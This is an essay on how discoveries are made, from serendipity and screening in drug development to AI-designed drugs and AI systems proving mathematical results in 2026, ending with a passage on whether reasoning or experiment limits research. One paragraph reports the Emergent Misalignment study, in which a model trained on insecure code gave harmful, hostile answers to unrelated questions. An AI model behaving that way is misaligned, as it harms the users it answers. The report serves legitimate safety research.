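Medicines are a good test of how discoveries happen because regulators keep a list of them. Companies need approval from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to sell a new drug in the United States, so researchers can count approved drugs instead of picking famous cases, and patents and papers usually show where each drug came from. But the list, like lists of famous discoveries, leaves out failures. Only about 12% of drug candidates win approval, a share that has changed little in decades, according to KSL's *AI companies run virtual drug trials*.

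### Three routes to a drug

Some drugs were discovered when somebody using a compound for one purpose noticed by chance that it had another effect, then tested that effect deliberately. *Phytochemicals in Drug Discovery* recounts that Herbert Fox at the drug company Roche made iproniazid in 1951 to treat tuberculosis. Doctors noticed that some patients became unusually cheerful and energetic on it, and in 1957 Kline and colleagues reported that it relieved depression. *Did Serendipity Contribute to the Discovery of New Antidepressant Drugs?* applies set criteria to such histories and finds that pure accidents are fairly rare. More often, a chance observation, frequently in laboratory animals, led to planned trials in patients, as it did with John Cade's lithium.

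Phenotypic screening starts with a test for a useful effect, such as killing a parasite or slowing the growth of tumour cells. Researchers run many compounds through it, keep the ones that work and try to improve them. They don't need to know how the compounds work, and may not find out until much later. Paul Ehrlich's syphilis drug, Salvarsan, is an early example. His team made 900 compounds and tested them in infected rabbits, according to *Phenotypic Screening in C. elegans*.

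Target-based discovery starts from a theory of the disease. Researchers choose a molecule in the body, usually a protein, that they think drives the disease, and look for a compound that acts on it. Imatinib, a drug for chronic myeloid leukaemia, was found this way. In 1960 researchers reported an abnormal chromosome in patients' white blood cells. By 1973 they knew it came from an exchange between chromosomes 9 and 22, and by 1985 that the exchange produced an abnormal enzyme, BCR-ABL. They suspected this enzyme made the cells cancerous, so chemists developed a compound to block it. The FDA approved imatinib in 2001.

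### How many drugs began with an accident?

In *Happy Accidents* (2007), one of the best-known cases for luck in medicine, the American doctor Morton Meyers argued that accidents lay behind many of the great medical advances of the twentieth century. He also argued that funders make such advances less likely when they insist on a detailed plan.

In *Serendipity in anticancer drug discovery* (2012), Hargrave-Thomas, Yu and Reynisson tried to count the drugs that began with an accident. They went through Meyers's book, two other histories and one article, and noted every drug whose story included both a chance event and someone who saw what it meant. They kept the small molecules in current use, searched a database for chemical relatives that treat the same condition, and compared the totals with the 1,437 small-molecule drugs on the market.

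| Where the accident happened | Direct finds | Derivatives | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory | 31 (2.2%) | 116 (8.1%) | 147 (10.2%) |
| Clinic | 53 (3.7%) | 147 (10.2%) | 200 (13.9%) |
| All | 84 (5.8%) | 263 (18.3%) | 347 (24.1%) |

Derivatives make up three-quarters of the 24% that people usually quote from this study. The count includes 21 derivatives of penicillin and 20 of the sedative chlordiazepoxide, one of which is Valium. For cancer drugs, the share is 15% (13 of 88) without derivatives and 35% with them.

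Most derivatives of drugs found by accident came from directed search. Chemists made amoxicillin on purpose, for example, starting from a molecule they knew worked. But they might never have made it if nobody had found penicillin, so there is good reason to include derivatives when estimating how much patients owe to accidents.

The 5.8% is also misleading because it compares 84 original finds with all drugs, including derivatives of drugs not found by accident. A fairer figure would be the accidental share of original finds. If none of the other 1,090 drugs were derivatives, that share would be 84 out of 1,174, or about 7%. If the other drugs came in families as large as the accidental ones, which average about four drugs, there would be roughly 264 other original finds, and the share would be 24%. The true figure is probably between the two.

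All of this depends on the 84 stories being right. Only nine of the drugs appear in all four sources, and 35 appear in just one. The list of derivatives also has mistakes. It includes progesterone as a derivative of norethindrone, but progesterone is a natural hormone that chemists isolated in the 1930s, and norethindrone was first made in 1951. The blood thinner dicoumarol is counted twice, once as an accident and once as a derivative of warfarin.

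Some of the discoveries counted as accidents are debatable too. Hargrave-Thomas and colleagues credit a family of cancer drugs to Stewart Alexander, an American army doctor who noticed, while investigating a disaster of December 1943, that a chemical weapon had destroyed people's white blood cells. But Louis Goodman and Alfred Gilman at Yale had started treating a lymphoma patient with nitrogen mustard in 1942. More surprisingly, the list of accidents includes imatinib, perhaps because its chemists had started from a compound that blocked a different enzyme. Studies can therefore differ on whether the same drug was found by design or by luck.

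Hargrave-Thomas and colleagues think that they missed many accidents, because scientists often don't report them. They may be right, but at least two of their four sources were about lucky discoveries, which would push the count up. They also define the clinical finds as drugs that helped with a condition other than the intended one, so describing them all as pseudo-serendipity seems backwards. One example is Dramamine, which its makers developed as an antihistamine. A patient in a trial noticed that it prevented travel sickness, which nobody had been trying to treat.

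### Screening against design

*How were new medicines discovered?* (Swinney and Anthony, 2011) is the best-known comparison of phenotypic screening and target-based discovery. It covers the 259 drugs that the FDA approved from 1999 to 2008, 75 of which were first in class, meaning that they worked in a new way. Of those 75, 50 were small molecules and 25 were biologics, which are mostly antibodies and other proteins. Phenotypic screening produced 28 of the small molecules and target-based work produced 17, even though companies mostly focused on targets in that period.

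Later drugs that worked the same way as an existing one showed the opposite pattern, with 83 coming from target-based work and 30 from phenotypic screening. This makes sense because once one drug has shown that acting on a target helps patients, other companies can pursue that target with much more confidence. Swinney and Anthony suggested that the focus on targets might help explain why so many new drug projects fail.

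Jörg Eder and colleagues at Novartis replied in 2014 with a study of 113 first-in-class drugs approved from 1999 to 2013. They credited 78 of these to target-based work and only eight to phenotypic screening. Much of the difference between the two studies' results comes from how they sorted the drugs.

| First-in-class drugs | Swinney and Anthony, 1999–2008 | Eder and colleagues, 1999–2013 |
|---|---|---|
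| Small molecules found through a target | 17 | 45 |
| Small molecules found without a target | 28 | 32 |
| Biologics | 25 | 34 |
| Other | 5 | 2 |
| Total | 75 | 113 |

Eder's team counted 33 of the 34 biologics as target-based, because researchers usually make an antibody to act on a particular protein. If we count biologics the same way in Swinney and Anthony's figures, target-based discoveries lead 42 to 28 even in the earlier period. Including biologics is reasonable if the question is how often a theory of the disease guided the work, but it doesn't help a chemist who wants to know the best way to find a small molecule.

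Eder's team also used a stricter definition of phenotypic screening, which required researchers to test a large number of mostly unselected compounds. Of the 32 small molecules found without a target, they classed 25 as "chemocentric" instead, because the work had started from a substance with known effects. For example, varenicline, which helps people stop smoking, came from a plant compound whose nicotine-like effects scientists had known since 1912. Of Swinney and Anthony's 28 drugs, only two, sirolimus and daptomycin, meet the stricter definition. Another five don't appear among Eder's 113 drugs, so the two teams must also have disagreed about which drugs were first in class.

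Timing accounts for most of the remaining difference. A typical drug in Eder's study was approved 22 years after the first publication about its target, type of molecule or medical idea. Drugs approved from 1999 to 2008 would therefore typically go back to between 1977 and 1986, when the tools for target-based work were only just becoming available. Of the 33 drugs found without a target, 29 originated before 1985. Swinney and Anthony had considered such a delay and saw no strong sign of it in their ten years of approvals, but they could easily have missed it in so short a period.

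Eder's case is stronger on this point, but neither study counted failed projects or measured what companies spent on each approach. If companies had spent ten times as much on target-based work, its 45 small molecules, against 32 found in other ways, would be a poor return.

A newer review, Sadri's *Is Target-Based Drug Discovery Efficient?* (2023), covered about 32,000 articles and patents from the past 150 years and found that target-based tests had produced only 9.4% of approved small-molecule drugs. Eder's figure is 57% (45 of 79). The two are compatible because Sadri included drugs from the many decades before anyone could run such tests, while Eder looked only at recent drugs that worked in a new way. Sadri's figure therefore describes well where the medicines in use came from, but it is a poor guide to how well target-based work performs now.

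### Is screening reasoning or luck?

Even when researchers chose a target, they seldom deduced the drug from it. Of the 45 target-based small molecules in Eder's study, 21 came from screening compounds against the target and 18 from modifying compounds already known to act on it or on something similar. Only six came from what Eder's team called rational design. Researchers usually worked out by reasoning what the drug should do, but they had to try many molecules to find one that did it.

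Researchers screen compounds systematically and with a goal. But like BASF's search for an ammonia catalyst, screening is blind in Donald Campbell's sense, because researchers don't know in advance which candidate will work. Calling this luck would be misleading, since the success of a large screen can be fairly predictable even when nobody can predict which compound will work. If one compound in 10,000 has the desired effect, a team that tests 10,000 compounds has about a 63% chance of finding at least one that works, and a team that tests 30,000 has about a 95% chance. Most of the reasoning goes into choosing the compounds and designing a test that identifies useful ones.

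Ivermectin was discovered through a deliberate search designed to make use of luck. Satoshi Ōmura was collecting soil bacteria in the hope of finding useful compounds, and the parasitologist William Campbell was looking for drugs against parasites. Campbell found that a bacterium Ōmura had isolated from Japanese soil made something that worked. The choice of soil sample was lucky, and some writers count successful screens like this one as accidents. *Phytochemicals in Drug Discovery*, for example, calls the discovery of ivermectin serendipitous.

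Accidents also happen during screening. Researchers first noticed sirolimus because it killed fungi, and only later learned that it suppresses the immune system, which is why doctors now give it to transplant patients. Ezetimibe, a cholesterol drug, came from a project aimed at a particular target, but the team found that their compound worked in some other way in animals. Swinney and Anthony classify it as a product of phenotypic screening, though it could just as well count as target-based work or as an accident.

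Screening for new drugs depends on having a good test, and some diseases don't have one. Of the 53 drugs that Hargrave-Thomas and colleagues trace to accidents in the clinic, 17 act on the brain and nerves. They think this is partly because researchers have few laboratory tests for mental illness or pain. Cells in a dish can't show that a drug makes people less depressed, but doctors can notice this in patients who are taking the drug for tuberculosis. Accidents thus seem to matter most where researchers know too little to search on purpose.

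### Drugs designed with AI

Drug companies now use AI to choose targets, design molecules and predict how those molecules will behave in the body. If this gives them real foresight, fewer of their drugs should fail in trials. AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker* summarises the trial stages: Phase 1 tests safety and dose in 20 to 100 people, Phase 2 looks for signs that the drug works in up to several hundred patients, and Phase 3 compares it with the alternative in 300 to 3,000 people.

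*Redefining drug discovery* reports that the first systematic count, in 2024, found that 21 of 24 AI-designed molecules had passed Phase 1 and about 40% had passed Phase 2. Heffernan, in *AI is finding drugs faster*, describes a larger census in the journal *Cancer Treatment Reviews* of 129 drugs that had entered human trials by March 2026. Roland (2026), in *IQVIA Institute's Global R&D Trends 2026 Report Finds Credible Signal*, compares small companies' AI programmes with other programmes at similar companies.

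| Group | Passed Phase 1 | Passed Phase 2 |
|---|---|---|
| AI drugs, 2024 count | 88% (21 of 24) | About 40% |
| AI drugs, 2026 census | 77.8% | 19.5% |
| AI programmes at small companies (Roland) | 75% | About the same as similar programmes |
| Whole industry (Heffernan) | 52% | 29% |

AI drugs seem to succeed more often than usual in Phase 1. Some estimates put the industry's usual success rate as low as 40%, but the FDA's estimate is about 70%, which would make the census figure only slightly better than normal. AI drugs show no clear advantage in Phase 2. PYMNTS's *AI Drug Developers Post Higher Trial Success as Deals Hit $46 Billion* gives a Phase 2 rate of 45% for companies built around AI, but Heffernan traces that figure to 46 programmes, about half of which had not finished.

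Multiplying the two rates gives the chance of passing both phases. For the whole industry, this is about 15% (0.52 × 0.29). For AI drugs, it is about 35% (0.88 × 0.40) in the 2024 count but about 15% (0.778 × 0.195) in the larger census. In the census, then, the advantage in Phase 1 has disappeared by the end of Phase 2. This comparison may somewhat understate how well AI drugs do, because 57% of the drugs in the census were for cancer, and cancer drugs fail more often than most.

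*Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology* sets out the usual explanation. Phase 1 mostly tests the molecule, including whether it is safe and how the body absorbs it, and AI has become good at designing molecules with these properties. Phase 2 tests the theory of the disease, so even a perfect inhibitor will fail if it targets the wrong protein. This fits Roland's account that companies mostly use AI to design molecules against known targets.

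But even the Phase 1 advantage may not come from AI. *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery* reports an objection by Bender and colleagues that most AI programmes work on well-understood biology, with chemistry that is less likely to cause safety problems. Such drugs might have passed Phase 1 without AI. To settle this, researchers would need to compare AI drugs with others aimed at equally familiar targets, using more results than they have now. Haque and Sai-Palm, in *Clinical-stage AI-enabled therapeutic assets*, counted 117 AI drugs that had entered trials by 2026, but according to IntuitionLabs only eight had completed Phase 2.

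It is also hard to say which drugs count as discovered by AI. In September 2026 the FDA approved lirafugratinib for a cancer of the bile duct, after tumours shrank in 46% of the 116 patients in a trial with no comparison group. Relay Therapeutics discovered the drug using a platform that combines machine learning with laboratory experiments. Yet in November AIAIAI.FYI still listed no approved AI-discovered drug. The site listed zasocitinib, a psoriasis pill, as the closest. In two Phase 3 trials, about 70% of patients on zasocitinib had clear or almost clear skin after 16 weeks, compared with 11% to 13% on placebo, and the FDA should decide in early 2027 whether to approve it. Its developers used physics simulations and machine learning to assess more than 13,000 compounds, but the target was already known. The head of research at Nimbus, which discovered the drug, rejects the label "first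 AI-approved drug".

Drugs for which AI also helped to pick the target are a harder test of foresight. *How well are AI-discovered drugs faring in the clinic?* (Bilodeau, 2026) reports that one of them, Verge Genomics's drug for the nerve disease ALS, got no further than an early trial. Insilico Medicine's rentosertib, for a disease that scars the lungs, has done better. AI chose both its target and its molecule, and a lead investigator of its Phase 2 trial says nobody had previously linked that target to scarring. In that trial of 71 patients, lung capacity rose by 98 ml over 12 weeks on the highest dose and fell by 20 ml on placebo. But the trial was mainly designed to test safety, and 12 weeks is short for a disease that progresses over years. A Phase 3 trial began in September 2026. It will treat about 320 patients for a year each, and its main results should come in late 2029.

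## How AI systems make discoveries, and how advances in AI were made

It will take until about 2029 to learn whether AI chose a good target for rentosertib. Mathematicians get their answers much sooner because software can check a proof step by step. This is partly why so many of the discoveries AI systems made in 2026 were in mathematics. Some of these systems also leave timed logs of what they tried, including the failures, which human discoverers seldom do.

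We can't learn from the logs how often people reasoned their way to discoveries in the past. If a program finds a proof by trying hundreds of ideas, we learn that this route works, but a person might have taken a different one. The same limit applied to BACON's rediscovery of Kepler's third law. However, BACON's programmers already knew that law, whereas nobody knew the answers in the cases below in advance.

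### From a stated goal to a checked proof

Every whole number splits into primes in only one way. In some larger number systems, called quadratic fields, this can fail, and mathematicians measure the failure with an object called the class group. In 1984 Henri Cohen and Hendrik Lenstra predicted how class groups behave on average. One of their predictions is that for any odd prime ℓ, the class groups of imaginary quadratic fields have an average of 2 elements that give the identity when combined with themselves ℓ times. Mathematicians had proved this for ℓ = 3 in 1971, but for ℓ = 5 they couldn't even show that the average stays below some fixed limit.

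Google DeepMind announced a proof for ℓ = 5 in December 2026. According to Radar Digital's *DeepMind claims proof of the Cohen-Lenstra conjecture* (2026), a system of AI agents called Cogentic developed it under the guidance of the mathematician Carlo Pagano. A Chinese report, 凤凰网's *谷歌隐藏版Gemini 4 攻破菲奖级数论难题！261页论文通过Lean验证* (2026), gives the order of events. Since 2000, the best limit on the average had been one that grows roughly as X^(1/4), where X is the size of the fields. Cogentic first reduced this to a power of log X, and then to a constant. The team then showed that the average is more than 1, and finally that it is 2.

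The main trick is simple to state. The elements in question satisfy 5x = 0, which ties together five copies of x. If we write y for 2x, then

2x = y and 2y = 4x = −x

Each of these relations involves only three elements, so Cogentic had replaced one problem of degree five with two linked problems of degree three, the kind mathematicians could already handle. It still had to show that the leftover errors average out to zero, and it borrowed from ergodic theory, a different branch of mathematics, to do so.

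Cogentic's design is close to Donald Campbell's recipe of variation and selection. A coordinating agent splits the problem into several directions, and other agents write proofs in parallel. Reviewing agents treat every step as wrong until it is shown to be correct. If they reject a draft, the system still keeps any intermediate results that pass review, and it records dead ends so later agents can avoid them. The coordinator is not allowed to guess the answer or favour a route. The search was blind only in that nobody knew which draft would work. The agents writing the proofs could draw on a great deal of number theory, and replacing 2x with y was hardly a random choice.

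Pagano understood the central idea only after Cogentic had finished the proof. He then turned the idea into a method for any odd prime and gave that method to the agents. They used it to find a new proof of the 1971 theorem and to improve a bound for ℓ = 7, among other results. People set the first goal and the later ones, and the agents did most of the reasoning in between.

### Two attempts on the Riemann hypothesis

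The Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859, holds that the important zeros of a certain function all lie on one line. If this is true, the primes are spread about as evenly as they could be. In the summer of 2026, Jarred Sumner, who works at Anthropic and isn't a mathematician, asked the company's model Claude to prove it. According to Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026), Claude tried 650 ideas and none worked. On a second attempt it ran about 60 sub-agents for a day and a half. Two of them developed the key ideas, 13 contributed to those ideas, and 30 tried to find new ones and failed. The rest checked the work or wrote it up. They didn't prove the hypothesis, but they proved that at least 67.2% of the zeros are on the line, up from the previous record of 41.6%.

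Anthropic's *How the one-half result was found* (2026) gives the log of the sub-agent that made the breakthrough. The coordinating Claude had just proposed seven new directions, based on what earlier agents had found, and launched four of them. It asked this agent to bound the number of zeros off the line by counting the negative values in a certain calculation. About 50 minutes in, the agent concluded that the count was zero wherever anyone could compute it, so there was nothing to study. An hour and a half later, it wrote out an argument based on counting the positive values instead, which put at least half of the zeros on the line. The agent first worried that the result was "too strong to be new", and the coordinator also expected it to be wrong.

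The result was a spillover relative to what Sumner asked for. Relative to the sub-agent's instructions, it was closer to pseudo-serendipity, because the instructions had named the goal and the agent reached it after its assigned route turned out to be empty. The surprise came from the agent's own reasoning, not from an outside accident like a stray spore. Most of the other directions led nowhere, and many have notes such as "no-go" in Anthropic's list. One produced a theorem, but nobody used it.

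Even this log doesn't show how the agent arrived at the argument, because the agent wrote almost nothing for 37 minutes before setting it out and the log leaves out its private reasoning. It is also unclear how much credit Sumner should get. Claude (2026), the paper that sets out the proof, credits him with posing the problem and guiding the investigation, but by Anthropic's account his messages were mostly encouragement, such as "keep going".

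Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, led the second attempt. He began working in earnest with Claude on 6 October, the day OpenAI announced a proof of a weaker version of the Riemann hypothesis. HeadTopics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (2026) reports that they tried several approaches before a combination of methods worked on 15 November. Their proof was 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. One independent checker accepted it in just over three minutes.

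Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* reports that Alpöge started from Sergei Stepanov's 1969 proof of a similar statement in a simpler setting. Stepanov's proof used a technique from calculus that doesn't work for whole numbers, so Alpöge replaced it with a chain of mathematical transformations, and Claude worked out how long the chain had to be. thezvi's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* quotes a note in which Alpöge writes that he guided them to the right setting but that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line". He doesn't yet fully understand the parts Claude supplied.

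This was directed search of the kind Simon described. Alpöge had a precise goal, a related problem that someone had already solved, and a reason to think the solution would carry over. The work also depended on what others had done. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* notes that another mathematician, Alessandro Maria Masullo, had been working without AI on a different proof and had an unfinished 900-page draft. It is less clear whether the successful proof needed new ideas. Jonathan Keating of Oxford told Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge* that OpenAI's earlier proof combined many things "that people had toyed with" but had not put together. His first impression was that the Riemann proof was quite different.

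The published proof may soon omit most of the search, as scientific papers usually do. Datta (2026) reports in *Claude AI-led proof may have finally unlocked 167-year-old math riddle* that one team has already cut the proof to about 76,000 lines, less than half a percent of the original.

### Generating programs and keeping the best

Program search makes the cycle of trial and selection explicit. Slashdot's *Google DeepMind Creates Super-Advanced AI That Can Invent New Algorithms* describes AlphaEvolve, which DeepMind announced in 2025, as a coding agent that adds an evolutionary approach to the company's Gemini language models. It works in a loop:

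1. A person supplies a starting program and a way to score any other program that does the same job.
2. A language model reads some of the best programs so far and suggests changes.
3. The system runs the new programs and scores them.
4. It keeps the promising ones and goes back to step 2.

AlphaEvolve's best-known result is a faster way to multiply two 4×4 grids of complex numbers. The schoolbook method needs 64 multiplications. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a shortcut for 2×2 grids that takes seven multiplications instead of eight, and using it twice gives 7 × 7 = 49 for the larger grid. AlphaEvolve found a method that needs 48. The old record had stood for 56 years, according to Weights & Biases' *Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve automates code discovery and breaks new math records*.

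The language model makes informed suggestions, but their scores aren't known in advance. The scores guide the search, much as wind tunnel measurements guided the Wright brothers.

Researchers have since tested AlphaEvolve on a fixed set of problems and counted the failures too. Wagner reports in *Researchers tested Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve AI coding agent on 67 mathematical problems* that it improved on the known solution to about 20 of the 67. A related DeepMind system, AlphaProof Nexus, solved 9 of 353 open problems (about 2.5%) from a collection by the mathematician Paul Erdős.

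AlphaProof Nexus also suggests that exact feedback may matter more than evolutionary search. Its full version kept a shared population of partial proofs and ranked them, much as AlphaEvolve does with programs. The Decoder's *Google Deepmind's AlphaProof Nexus solves decades-old math problems* reports that a much simpler version without the shared population could prove the same nine results, though it cost more on the hardest ones. Each agent in the simple version wrote a proof in Lean, read the error messages and tried again. But DeepMind made this comparison on problems the full version had already solved, so it doesn't show how many of the nine the simple version would have solved on a typical attempt.

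### A search for something interesting

AlphaEvolve can't start without a way to score its attempts, but a search that Anthropic described in September 2026 began with a much vaguer request. The company's biologists asked Claude to look through a huge DNA database for "interesting new examples" of reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* reports that 950 agents spent 21 hours searching, picked out 3,500 of the enzymes and narrowed those to 20. One agent noticed a repeating pattern of DNA next to the gene for an odd-looking enzyme. The pattern resembles the one in CRISPR, the bacterial system that biologists adapted to edit genes.

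According to NDTV's *Did AI Discover A New Gene-Editing Tool?*, earlier research had already identified the enzyme, and Anthropic claims to have noticed the pattern beside it and suggested that the two form a system. Nobody yet knows what the system does. CRISPR had a similar start. In 1987 Japanese researchers studying a gene in *E. coli* came across strange repeats next to it, and experiments showed about 20 years later that the repeats help bacteria fight viruses.

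The biologists were looking for unusual enzymes and found one, so the search succeeded, but they hadn't asked for repeats or anything like CRISPR. In Yaqub's scheme, this comes closest to the Stephanian type, in which a solution is found before the problem it solves, though in this case it is uncertain whether they found a solution at all.

How much of this was Claude's own work is disputed. Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who recently finished a doctorate at the University of Copenhagen, says his team's unpublished research describes "essentially the same finding" and that he used Claude extensively in that research. Cumhuriyet's *Claude'un keşfettiği açıklanan enzim sistemin arkasındaki gerçek! Enzimi yıllardır çalışan biyolog açıkladı* reports his view that the main question is whether Claude reasoned its way to the result or was partly guided by his team's work. Anthropic replied that it doesn't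 train Claude on what users type and that its biologists can't see those conversations. Mestre hasn't accused anyone of deliberate copying. He thinks it more likely that people had a larger role in steering the search than Anthropic suggested.

If Anthropic is right, this is a multiple discovery, which fits the view that large DNA databases had made it possible for many people to find the pattern. If Mestre is right about the steering, the agents searched quickly and usefully, but people chose where to look. A complete log of the prompts could largely settle this.

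### Solving a problem and finding one

In *Artificial intelligence for science*, the cognitive scientists Battleday and Gershman (2024) distinguish an "easy problem" from a "hard problem". In the easy problem, which may be very hard in practice, somebody has already specified the inputs, the desired outputs and how to score the result. The hard problem is to come up with the problem itself. A scientist has to decide which facts a theory should explain and what limits it must respect, and often has to revise both after discovering that the original question was the wrong one.

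Their best example is oxygen. In the 1980s a program called STAHLp worked out the role of oxygen from two statements about mercury, one of which was false. But its programmers had chosen those two statements from many conflicting observations. In Antoine Lavoisier's time, most European chemists didn't think air took part in chemical reactions, and they seldom measured it. Lavoisier had to decide that chemistry had to account for air before he could see that the weights before and after a reaction should balance, and look for whatever was missing. This objection is stronger than the one to BACON because it covers the choice of goal as well as the choice of data.

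Battleday and Gershman held that existing algorithms could not solve even the modest versions of the hard problem that graduate students regularly solve. The results of 2026 make it possible to test this claim.

| Result | Who chose the problem? | What decided which ideas to keep? | Did the result match the request? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen–Lenstra for ℓ = 5 | Cohen and Lenstra, in 1984 | Reviewing agents, then Lean | Yes |
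| 67.2% of zeros on the line | Sumner chose the hypothesis; Claude chose the narrower questions | Reviewing agents, then Lean | No |
| Riemann hypothesis | Riemann, in 1859; Alpöge chose the starting point | Lean, for the final proof | Yes |
| 48 multiplications | Researchers at DeepMind | A score | Yes |
| CRISPR-like system | Anthropic's biologists chose the enzymes; the agents judged what was interesting | The judgement of agents and scientists | Partly |

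The modest part of the claim no longer holds, at least in mathematics. The coordinating Claude made up new questions from the results of earlier ones. The sub-agent then found that its question had no content and replaced it with a better one. A doctoral student who did this would get credit for finding a problem. Cogentic also changed how it represented the ℓ = 5 problem, which is one of the tasks that Battleday and Gershman say earlier programs left to people.

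The larger part of the claim is about deciding, as Lavoisier did, that a whole field should pay attention to something it had ignored. None of the five cases tests this, because people had chosen the subject before the AI system started. *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (Bisht, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) argues that this is still usual in the natural sciences. In the search for better battery materials, for example, an AI system can propose compounds that conduct well, but a person has to decide whether conductivity matters more than ease of manufacture. Bisht, Kumar and colleagues don't dispute that AI can work autonomously in mathematics, where a proof checker responds in seconds. In chemistry, making a new material can take months, and the result may be hard to interpret.

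Bisht and colleagues also asked 12 leading models for hypotheses in two scientific fields and found that the answers tended to converge. This would weaken any search that depends on variety, because running 950 agents doesn't give 950 independent chances of a discovery if most of them have the same idea. Convergence might also make multiple discoveries more common, for the same reason that crowding into popular topics does.

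### Measured laws and forgotten experiments

People made most of the advances that led to these systems. Harry Law argues in *Theory-Free Takeoff* (2026) that AI progresses through trial and error rather than scientific revolutions, and a good deal of evidence supports this. In 2020, for example, Noam Shazeer of Google tested several small changes to one component of the transformer, the type of network behind today's language models. Some helped, and many later models adopted one of them. In his paper, *GLU Variants Improve Transformer*, Shazeer offered no explanation for their success and attributed it to "divine benevolence".

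Scaling laws are the best evidence for planned, quantitative work. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Jared Kaplan and colleagues trained many models of different sizes and measured their loss, which is how badly they predict the next piece of text. When they used each amount of computing power as well as they could, the loss followed a simple formula:

loss ∝ compute^(−0.05)

Ten times as much computing power therefore cuts the loss by about 11% (1 − 10^(−0.05)), and halving the loss would take about a million times as much (2²⁰). Kaplan's team found the exponent in their measurements, much as Balmer found his formula for hydrogen, and no theory had predicted it. A group at Baidu had reported similar patterns in 2017.

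Researchers can use a formula like this to predict some results in advance. OpenAI predicted GPT-4's final loss before it finished training the model, based on models that had used at most a ten-thousandth of the computing power. In Simonton's terms, the developers had a high *v* for the loss, though they couldn't predict everything the model would be able to do.

More careful measurement also exposed a mistake in Kaplan and colleagues' advice to put most of any extra computing power into larger models. Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained over 400 models for *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022) and found that the amount of training text should grow just as fast as the model. They tested this with Chinchilla, which had 70 billion parameters, or adjustable numbers. It beat Gopher, a model with four times as many, using about the same computing power. This part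 of AI research has been closer to engineering by measurement than to theory or blind trial.

Other findings began with accidents. Around 2021 Yuri Burda and Harri Edwards at OpenAI were training small networks to do arithmetic. The networks memorised the examples they had seen but failed on new ones, which normally means that further training is pointless. According to a 2024 article in MIT Technology Review, they left some experiments running for days instead of hours by mistake, and found that the networks had learned to solve new examples. They and their colleagues called this "grokking". In one case, the network memorised its examples within 1,000 training steps but needed almost a million to get new ones right.

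In a deliberate follow-up, *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023), Neel Nanda and colleagues analyzed a small network that had learned to add numbers that wrap around like hours on a clock. They showed that the network added the numbers by turning them into rotations, and that it had been gradually developing this method well before its scores improved. This is an example of Simon's surprise heuristic, with one group mapping the phenomenon and another finding its mechanism.

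The discovery of emergent misalignment was serendipitous. Jan Betley, Owain Evans and colleagues were studying whether language models can describe their own habits, and had trained a model to write code with hidden security flaws as part of that work. They noticed that it also behaved badly in conversations unrelated to code. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), they report that the model gave harmful or hostile answers to a set of selected questions about 20% of the time, while the original model never did. The effect disappeared when the training examples made clear that the user wanted insecure code for a class. Before publishing, the team took the unusual step of asking other researchers to rate how surprising various possible results would be, without saying which were real. The researchers rated the real results as highly surprising.

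These two findings don't show how common accidents are in AI research. Both mainly helped people understand models, so we need to look at the improvements themselves to learn what made models better.

Hans Gundlach and colleagues did this in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025). An earlier study had implied that better algorithms cut the computing power needed to train a language model to a given standard by a factor of about 22,000 between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach's team removed important innovations one at a time from small models, and the ones they tested accounted for less than a factor of 10 in total. Most of the gain they could explain came from the switch from an older type of network to the transformer, whose advantage grew with computing power. Law's picture of trial and error would fit better if thousands of small tweaks had been responsible.

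The transformer came from a directed search. Ashish Vaswani and colleagues at Google wanted a better translation system, and in *Attention Is All You Need* (2017) they explained the reason for their new design. Older networks read a sentence one word at a time, whereas a transformer can process all the words at once during training, which makes much better use of modern chips. The transformer trained faster and translated better, as they had intended. They also hoped to use the design for images and sound. But if Gundlach's team is right, no experiment at the scale of 2017 could have measured most of the transformer's later value.

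## What the record implies for forecasts of research speeded up by AI

"Research acceleration" is the factor by which AI raises the speed of progress over what people would achieve without it. Forecasting it requires some view of the current "bottleneck", the stage of research that limits the speed of the whole. AI systems that reason well and quickly could help enormously if researchers are mostly short of good ideas, but may help much less if researchers mostly have to wait for experiments or luck.

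### Is reasoning or experiment the main limit?

Some people think that a lack of resources limits technology much more than a lack of reasoning does. On this view, breakthroughs go to whoever happened to be experimenting in the right direction, and we decide afterwards that those people were smarter. Suppose 100 people each pick a product to resell online and one makes a fortune. The winner can explain why it was a good choice, and we never hear from the other 99. The best argument for this view is that experts in most fields want more experiments and better laboratories, while clever graduate students are plentiful.

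Others think that reasoning is the main limit. They argue that a human brain runs on a few watts, and that people outdid other animals by thinking and cooperating better, not by starting with more materials. Anyone can already order DNA and have a company make the protein it encodes, so in their view we lack a good enough theory of what proteins do. Some go further and claim that a powerful enough mind could derive Newton's laws, and perhaps relativity, from a few minutes of video. One objection is that many wrong theories would fit the same video. For example, a simple pattern fits Ptolemy's table of refraction exactly but isn't the law of refraction.

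The protein example has turned out partly right. Google DeepMind's program AlphaFold can now predict the shapes of a great many proteins, which has saved researchers a lot of experiments. But *A Quest for AI Knowledge* (Gans, 2025) describes AlphaFold as interpolating between known structures. Those savings therefore depended on the decades biologists had already spent working out structures by experiment.

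If resources are the main limit, discoveries should come soon after the necessary tools, and it should matter little who is working on the problem. Harwit found that most recent discoveries in astronomy came within five years of a new technique, which fits the first prediction. The second fits the evidence less well, because some physicists' papers do consistently better than others'.

If reasoning is the main limit on discovery, we should find discoveries that came long after people had everything they needed, and theories that saved many trials. History has examples of both. Biologists ignored Mendel's laws for 34 years, and Le Verrier's calculation let Galle find Neptune in one night. But Haber could use theory to choose the pressure and not the catalyst, so BASF still had to test about 2,500 substances.

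I doubt that either side can be right about research in general, because what limits progress differs between fields and even between stages of one project. If AI makes reasoning much faster, experiments will become the limit even in fields where they weren't before.

### If thinking becomes ten times faster

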